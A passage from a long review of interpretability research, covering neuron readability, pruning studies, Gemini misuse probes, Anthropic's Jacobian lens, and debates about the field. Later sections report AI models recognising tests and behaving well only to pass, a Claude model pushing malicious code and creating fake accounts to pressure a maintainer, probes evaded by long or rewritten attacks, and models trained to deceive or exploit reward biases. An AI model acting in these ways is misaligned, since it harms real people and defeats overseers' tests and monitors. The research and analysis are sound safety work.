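Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread both examples from InceptionV1. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he argues that the car-and-cat neuron detects a V shape shared by cars and cats. He also found that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car. A theory that changed the direction of the field had relied heavily on this single circuit. He knows of no other published circuit of its kind, though that may only be because few people have looked for one.

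He proposes instead what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron begins with one job and picks up related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it combines a pair of letters with an unrelated phrase.

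If a network packs features together only because they don't interfere, the groupings should be arbitrary, whereas under recursive generalization each new job should be close to one the neuron already has. Cammarata reports that the second pattern held everywhere he looked. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, as when "do it yourself" leads to plumbing, plumbing to water, and water to sailing. As a control, researchers could mix the passages that activate two different neurons and count how often the same investigator still finds a link. This matters because the annotators who studied BERT for Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons, and the patterns changed with the dataset.

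The retraining experiment is stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

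If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to read, changing the architecture without adding neurons should not have fixed the problem. The result therefore counts against superposition as the explanation for that layer. It doesn't directly explain the original network, so Cammarata also retrained the old architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They seemed to spread into neighbouring concepts, as his theory predicts.

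However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neuron-based explanations of AlexNet, an early image network, are less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and may have similar design faults, so this result is only weak evidence about current models.

### Counting the jobs of a neuron

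Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, although many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the MLPs of most current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the incoming vector $x$:

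$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The first factor therefore works as a gate, and the second usually determines the sign of $a$. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a vector learned in training. When $a$ is negative, the neuron subtracts a multiple of $w$, which may serve a different purpose from adding one.

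This makes the headline figure weaker than it seems. If the two poles of every neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and for many of them the two functions could differ.

The count also depends on whether weaker activations are included. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump whose weaker activations include MAGA hats and people around Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and it is unclear whether to count these as one concept or three. His tool also reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but on closer inspection the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He treats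 all of these figures as rough and says he gave a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

Between the 1.7% figure in 2023 and the 90% figure in 2026, the models changed, the tools improved, and the standard shifted from whether a description predicts a neuron's activity to whether that activity has one main theme. The increase therefore cannot be attributed to the networks alone. Applying the new procedure to the old models would show how much each change contributed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

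Counting a neuron's computations is one way to avoid arguing about its concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, traced which earlier neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drive each neuron's activation and how later ones use its output. The researchers then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Counting modes depends less on a reader's sense of what belongs together, but someone still has to decide how different two patterns must be to count as separate modes.

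Another way to interpret a neuron is to look only at what it contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, takes this approach. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs have nothing in common. An automated description based on when the neuron is active does not mention John.

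Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates internal vectors into words and can be noisy. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers an older objection to neurons, that each layer might encode concepts differently.

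Which way of counting is better depends on the purpose. The neuron's output can help explain why the model wrote "John", but using the same neuron to detect religious text would produce false alarms when people ask about password security.

### Scoring a written description

Researchers can describe neurons automatically in the same way as SAE features. One language model writes a description, and another uses it to predict the neuron's activity. Tigges and colleagues extended this method by letting AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it. They then tested the descriptions in three ways, each of which can miss a different kind of error.

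In detection, a judge model reads the description and a passage of text and predicts whether the neuron will be active. The judge was right 95% of the time when it had to tell active passages from random text, but random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "western American states" would do almost as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention any of those states. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would be a much harder test.

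A score of 95% can also hide many false alarms if a neuron is rarely active. Suppose it is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on active and inactive passages alike. In 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly pick out 4,995 inactive ones. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picked out would be active. The description may still summarise the neuron well, but nobody could use it to predict reliably where the neuron will be active in ordinary text.

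In the simulation test, the model has to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers first ablate the neuron and measure the damage to the language model's predictions. They then replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how much of the damage disappears. At strong activations, the simulations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone in this test.

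This is more informative than a correlation between real and simulated activations, because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model. But the 73% is a share of a ceiling, not of all the damage. If the ceiling were 80% of the damage, for example, the simulation would have repaired 58% of the damage. The test also replaces only one neuron at a time. If researchers replaced thousands at once, small errors in the simulations might cancel out or build up from layer to layer.

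In input synthesis, a model uses a neuron's description to write new text that should activate the neuron. These texts produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard with a badly wrong description, unless the model could try many drafts and keep the best. The test can't show that a description is complete, though. Text full of references to Colorado might activate the Colorado neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus, even if the description omitted the neuron's response to tornadoes.

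Input synthesis maximises a neuron's activation, and simulation was tested where activations were already strong. This focus on strong activations would be reasonable if weak ones hardly mattered, as Tigges and colleagues argue. They found that neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that the descriptions were also more precise in those ranges.

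### Whether weak activations matter

Tigges and colleagues tested the effect of weak activations by removing them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects which MLPs (the experts) process each token. The selected experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of these activations and set the other 3,776, or 92.2%, to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

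Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a large amount of text. If it starts at 2.0, an increase of 2.9% adds 0.058. This could be a slight deterioration everywhere, or an increase of 5.8 on one token in 100, which would make the correct token about 330 times less probable in those cases and leave the rest unaffected. The average is the same either way, but the second would be a serious problem for anyone studying rare behaviour. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the pruned model's reasoning by bringing back a further group of activations, which suggests that pruning had done some damage to the reasoning that didn't show in the average.

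A small increase in loss can also take a lot of compute to undo. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. As an invented example for neurons, suppose that ten times as much training compute would lower the loss from 2.0 to 1.9, and that the relationship is similar slightly above 2.0. An increase in loss of 0.058 would then cancel out an almost fourfold increase in compute. Nanda replied that the argument seemed right but that the correct curve for converting loss to compute is usually hard to find.

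All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep if loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token.

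In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The table shows the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. Each total is the number of neurons needed divided by the share.

| Gemma 3 model | All neurons | Share needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | About 37,000 | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
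| 27 billion parameters | About 1.33 million | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

Both headlines follow from these two rows. From the smallest model to the largest, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold and the share needed for a given token fell to 0.57 of its value in the smallest model, so the number needed grew about 20-fold (36 × 0.57). Larger models can be presented as cleaner because the share of neurons they can do without on a given token rose from 62.1% to 78.5%, or as less clean because the number of activations a person would have to read to account for one token rose from 14,000 to 286,000.

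The increase was smaller in the other model families, which covered narrower ranges of model sizes. It was 6.1-fold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite. In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

The fixed percentage may exaggerate the growth. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. If the smallest model had a loss of 3.5 and the largest 2.0, the limit would let pruning add 0.10 to the first and only 0.058 to the second. If the same absolute increase were allowed for both, more neurons could be removed from the larger model. By Bushnaq's argument, however, a given increase matters more when the loss is low, which is a reason to be stricter with the larger model. The study would need to repeat the comparison at several limits to show how much this choice matters.

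The group also found that the original 7.8% counted only neurons in the experts selected by the router. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With those neurons included, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the 2.9% limit, which is more than the original figure but still a small minority.

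Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will be active mostly on code, whatever they individually detect. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on the model from Goodfire's study, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

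### Whether MLP neurons need superposition

Even if most neurons are readable, superposition may occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026) thinks a well-trained transformer close to its full capacity has something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*).

Her argument starts from interference. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $k$ unrelated features are active with strength one, the noise in reading any other feature is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 4,096 dimensions and 40 active features, this is roughly 0.1, which a later layer can tolerate or filter out. If the neurons that compute new features also used superposition, they would add more noise in every layer. A network might be able to correct these errors along the way, but Linsefors thinks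 the correction would probably use more resources than it saved.

She also points out that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. The 1.33 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model all write into a stream only a few thousand numbers wide. Further evidence comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into simpler parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas heavy superposition should produce more. This evidence holds only as far as VPD can be trusted to find all the parts.

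One experiment is weaker evidence against this view than it first seemed. A toy network with 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 separate functions, and it did better than if it had computed 50 of them and ignored the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to noise in the network's residual stream, which unintentionally mixed the inputs together in the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. This rules out one apparent example of neurons computing in superposition, but does not prove that they never do.

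Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but work by Shone and Dunlap suggests how each neuron could still have a clear meaning. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A combination of such neurons can therefore represent a fact. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 neurons out of 100. A network could not keep so many overlapping combinations apart, but it does not need a separate neuron for every fact.

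If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's argument has less effect on SAEs than its title suggests. Many of the SAEs in the studies discussed so far work on the residual stream, where she does expect superposition. Researchers could try to describe the stream as a sum of neuron outputs, since every neuron adds a known vector to it, but they would also have to account for what the attention heads add.

### Readable neurons and an understood network

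Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, replied that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. He put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at below 0.01%. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture.

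Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Researchers can have a good short description of a neuron without knowing what it contributes to a particular answer. For example, the permutation networks discussed earlier all contained readable patterns, but many did not fit even the best explanation of how those patterns produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

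The effects of neurons may be hard to predict in combination. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but towards a third, unrelated task when added together. A neuron similarly adds a fixed vector at a variable strength, and thousands of neurons do this at once. If the later layers treated neuron outputs as they treated Hewitt's vectors, a correct description of each neuron would not be enough to predict their combined effect. But Hewitt optimised his vectors to have these effects, and nobody has shown that a model's own neurons often behave like this at their normal strengths.

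Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, provided evidence for the other side in November 2025, when its researchers showed that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. inneratom-ai credits this result as foundational even while criticising Goodfire. The figure of 286,000 neurons per token is the number needed to preserve the model's predictions on text in general, including its grammar, style and factual knowledge. A circuit only has to explain one behaviour, such as how the model chooses between two answers, and most of those neurons may be irrelevant to that.

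A more direct test would replace many neurons with simulations at once. Researchers could start with one circuit, replace all its neurons' activations with values predicted from the written descriptions, and check whether the model still gives the same answers. They could then extend the test to a whole layer, and later to several. If performance collapsed even though each description had done well on its own, the descriptions would be missing something important, such as weak activations or the exact balance between neurons. The existing results can't settle this, because 73% recovery for one neuron is compatible with performance either collapsing or holding up.

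The text used to test neuron descriptions also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) argues that results on ordinary documents are not enough because the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, strings known to make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment. As a minimum, it proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. A description of a neuron as active on requests for weapons would fail this test if the neuron were active only when the prompt made the request obvious.

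Some researchers care more about practical results than about whether the parts add up to a full account of the network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now prefers to work directly on safety problems and measure progress on them. By this standard, neurons do fairly well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples. These neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained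 methods.

Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. It also helped explain what happens when developers try to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the information rather than remove it.

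## Use on frontier models, and what developers and critics conclude

Shone and Dunlap worked with open models that anyone can download. The companies that build the largest models have also begun to use interpretability methods on their own systems, where nobody knows the true mechanisms and a wrong interpretation can affect users.

### Monitoring requests to Gemini

Google DeepMind has added probes to the public versions of its Gemini models to detect people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments that informed this decision. Having a second language model read every request instead could double the cost. A probe adds very little, because it reads activations that Gemini has to compute anyway.

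The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. They then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which combined a request with the code of several software projects. These are some of the results:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
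| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax (uses the highest-scoring tokens) | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The first two probes fail because they average scores across the prompt. Suppose an ordinary token scores −1, the ten tokens of a harmful request score +20 each, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.1, so the probe catches the attack, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is almost −1, so the probe misses it. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still outweigh them.

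Using only the highest score prevents this dilution, but gives long prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scored above the threshold by accident, 0.01% of prompts with 100 tokens would cause a false alarm, and so would about 59% of prompts with 900,000. For further experiments, the researchers chose a compromise that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive.

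Long prompts caused problems for probes and also for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that the researchers prompted to classify requests. The model missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones.

The rolling-window probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. More generally, a monitor's accuracy can change when a model is optimised against it.

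The random seed mattered less than the probe's design. The researchers trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For the typical design, selecting the seed this way lowered the test error by only 0.003, while switching from the linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. But some of the rejected seeds did much better on the test data than the chosen ones, so performance on the validation prompts only imperfectly predicted performance on the test prompts.

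When a probe passed the 8% of prompts it was least sure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. This use of interpretability depends entirely on whether the probe stays accurate on the prompts users send, and involves no claim about how Gemini works.

### What the Jacobian lens reads

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Unlike training a probe, using the lens doesn't require choosing a question in advance.

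The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. Models represent information differently in different layers, so the logit lens often gives meaningless words for earlier layers. The Jacobian lens estimates what an activation will contribute to the last layer before decoding it into words.

A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector for a small change in one number of the intermediate activation. The researchers calculate an average Jacobian for each layer $\ell$:

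$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;s\,\geq\,t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}$$

Here $h_t^{\ell}$ is the activation at position $t$, and $z_s$ is the final vector at position $s$. The average covers every position $t$ where the activation could change, every position $s \ge t$ where the effect could appear, and 1,000 prompts $p$ resembling language-model training text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

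Averaging over many prompts separates a concept from its use in one prompt. Suppose that, in a prompt about currencies, strengthening a direction for France raises the logit for "euro" by 6 and the logit for "France" by 1. In nine other prompts, it raises the logit for "France" by 2 and leaves "euro" unchanged. The average increase across the ten prompts is 1.9 for "France" and 0.6 for "euro", so the lens labels the direction "France". A word therefore ranks high if the activation tends to make the model more likely to say it, immediately or later, across many contexts, though the model may never say it in the prompt under study.

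In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show only the next word of the output.

### Checks on the lens

The researchers built the lens from effects on the model's output, so some agreement between the lens and the model's answers is unavoidable. They therefore also tested the lens by changing the model's activations. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the lens's direction for soccer with the one for rugby and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

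A stricter experiment tested whether other directions for the same concept would work equally well. The researchers made a vector for each concept from the model's activations when it was asked about that concept. They split the vector into a part made of a few lens directions, which typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then repeated the swaps with each part scaled to the same size. The new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the first part and in 5% with the remainder. The success rate with the original lens directions was 88%.

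When the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their normal values in every layer, the remainder had no effect in this experiment, so its small influence must have passed through those directions. The difference between 59% and 5% is still partly a result of the method, because the lens directions were chosen for their effect on words, which is also what the experiment measures.

A training experiment tested the underlying idea more strictly. If a model reasons silently using representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in the same situations without the interruption, which they had not trained directly. Most of the improvement disappeared when they ablated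 the new representations.

The lens can miss information that the model is using. In one comparison, the model read the same passage after two different questions. When it had to continue the passage, it correctly used the past tense, but "past" did not appear in the readings. When the question was about when the events took place, "past" did appear. The absence of "deceive" from a reading would therefore be poor evidence that a model is not deceiving. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and the part of an activation it describes never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

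An outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, concludes that the lens has found something significant but warns against overinterpreting explanations made after the fact. It also notes that the lens identifies variables but not the algorithm that computes them. For example, seeing "nine" and then "seven" suggests that the model squared 3 and subtracted 2, but doesn't show how it did either.

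The J-lens may not work equally well on every model. Anthropic reports most results for Sonnet 4.5 and confirmed the main ones on two other Claude models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This is evidence against assuming that the J-lens reliably improves on the logit lens in any transformer. It doesn't refute the findings on Claude, because the GPT-2 models are far smaller and older.

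Part of the problem is that the original lens gives every position equal weight in its average, although some contribute very noisy gradients (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). If nine positions had a rate of change of +1 and the tenth had −20, the average would be −1.1, which has the wrong sign for the first nine. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and learns a weight for each group. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that produce poor readings. It also calculates the gradients differently and filters out some spurious words.

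In their evaluations, the J++ lens was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Researchers can recognise a poor reading in these tests because they know which steps should appear. When they investigate an unexpected action, they have no known answer to compare with, so a strange word could be noise or what they are looking for.

### When a model recognises the test

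Behavioural tests can also mislead, and internal measurements can reveal when they do. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

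The 0% could have meant that the model was well behaved or that it recognised the tests. The original scores could not distinguish between these explanations, but the intervention provided evidence for the second. The paper on the Jacobian lens describes a similar result. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings during some evaluations, and ablating the corresponding representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour.

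This explanation can be tested. If the rate had stayed at 0% when the awareness was reduced, the tests would have looked more trustworthy. If subtracting random vectors of the same length also produced 8%, the likely cause would be general disruption. Even if both checks favour the explanation, 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because steering removed the awareness only partly and may have changed other things. A different steering strength could also have given a different rate.

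### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

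The transcripts show what the model did, but less clearly whether it treated the maintainer as a real person or as part of the exercise. The difference matters because a model that mistakes reality for a simulation needs a different remedy from one that knowingly harms someone to complete a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The earlier incidents differed in that the instructions falsely told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

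Internal evidence could help to distinguish these explanations. If the Jacobian lens showed "fake" just before the model created the accounts, this would suggest that the model represented the situation as a simulation. The word alone would not be conclusive, because a model can represent a possibility that it then rejects. Researchers could replay the transcript up to that point many times, replace the representation of "fake" with that of "real", and count how often the model still created the accounts. A fall in the count would support the idea that the model acted because it took the situation for a simulation. If the swap demonstrably changed how the model described the situation but not what it did, this would count against the idea.

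XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing that recognition, as they did in Sonnet 4.5. If bad behaviour returned, as it did in that model, better training could not be the whole explanation.

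So far, Anthropic has found incidents mainly by searching text. It found the three earlier ones by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, but found no other case as serious.

Readings of internal representations are easier to check in models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The Jacobian lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in one such model, which wrote malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in another, which exploited biases in the models that scored its answers. Like the auditing games, these cases show that a tool can reveal an intention that researchers trained into a model, but intentions that arise without such training may leave weaker traces.

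### Whether full understanding is the right goal

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should not expect to explain a large model from its parts. They compare models to other complex systems, noting that meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule and psychologists do not explain a decision by listing each neuron's contribution. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. If such a short explanation were enough, they say, the model could probably be far smaller.

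Their most important point for safety is that such an explanation could be right about almost everything and still miss what a safety researcher needs to know. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and dangerous behaviour often occurs in unusual cases.

They also think the field has a poor record. They cite saliency maps, the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In that study, researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and these components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

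The argument about compression is stronger against a complete account of a model than against a claim about one behaviour, which can be short and still correct. The argument also does not show that higher-level methods avoid the problem of unusual cases. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Probes and steering vectors work at this level, and an attention probe on Gemini still missed most attacks in long prompts. But the useful results on Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 later came from such methods, which supports their recommendation.

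Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, is more hopeful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Nobody designs what a network learns, so having built it helps less than Potts implies, but complete access to its internals is a real advantage over biology.

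Potts also disputes that the field has produced nothing useful. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, and studying how transformers represent position helped make long inputs possible. Some of these examples count as interpretability only if the term covers almost any careful analysis of a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise a narrower programme, so both sides can be partly right about how useful the field has been.

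Potts concedes that interpretability had no safety success story as of August 2025. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour. Developers found the causes without analysing circuits and fixed the problem by changing the training and the system prompt. Potts thinks someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing for now. Potts would still invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 are an early example of such a failure, and interpretability did help there.

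Cammarata's view of neurons leads to the most optimistic conclusion. If most neurons have one readable job, researchers already have something close to a list of a model's parts and can concentrate on how the parts interact. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire studied open models, and testingthewaters points out that outsiders do not know whether the techniques apply to companies' models with unpublished architectures. A readable list of parts would also not answer most of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, because unusual behaviour may come from unusual combinations of parts.

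### Two research teams change course

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up full reverse-engineering as its main goal partly because of its experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations with few active features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says this work taught the team little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, since nobody knew how much error would be acceptable. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the probes for harmful requests, where SAEs did worse than expected.

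The team now recommends proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a more distant goal. Success on a good proxy would make researchers more confident that they are closer to the real goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example, because simple steering was more effective there than complex methods. The team does not rule out that more ambitious research could succeed with enough time.

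Some critics think this approach will miss the most important discoveries. One commenter on the post argues that nobody can predict how a fundamental breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work this way. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and a better score will end up pursuing only the score.

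Anthropic's team has made a similar change, though more out of urgency. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

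One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is the growing need to investigate incidents. These are good reasons to want reliable internal methods, but they are not evidence that the current ones are reliable. The first may also make the methods harder to check, since researchers will have less written reasoning to compare with the internal readings.

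### Whether success on a proxy task carries over

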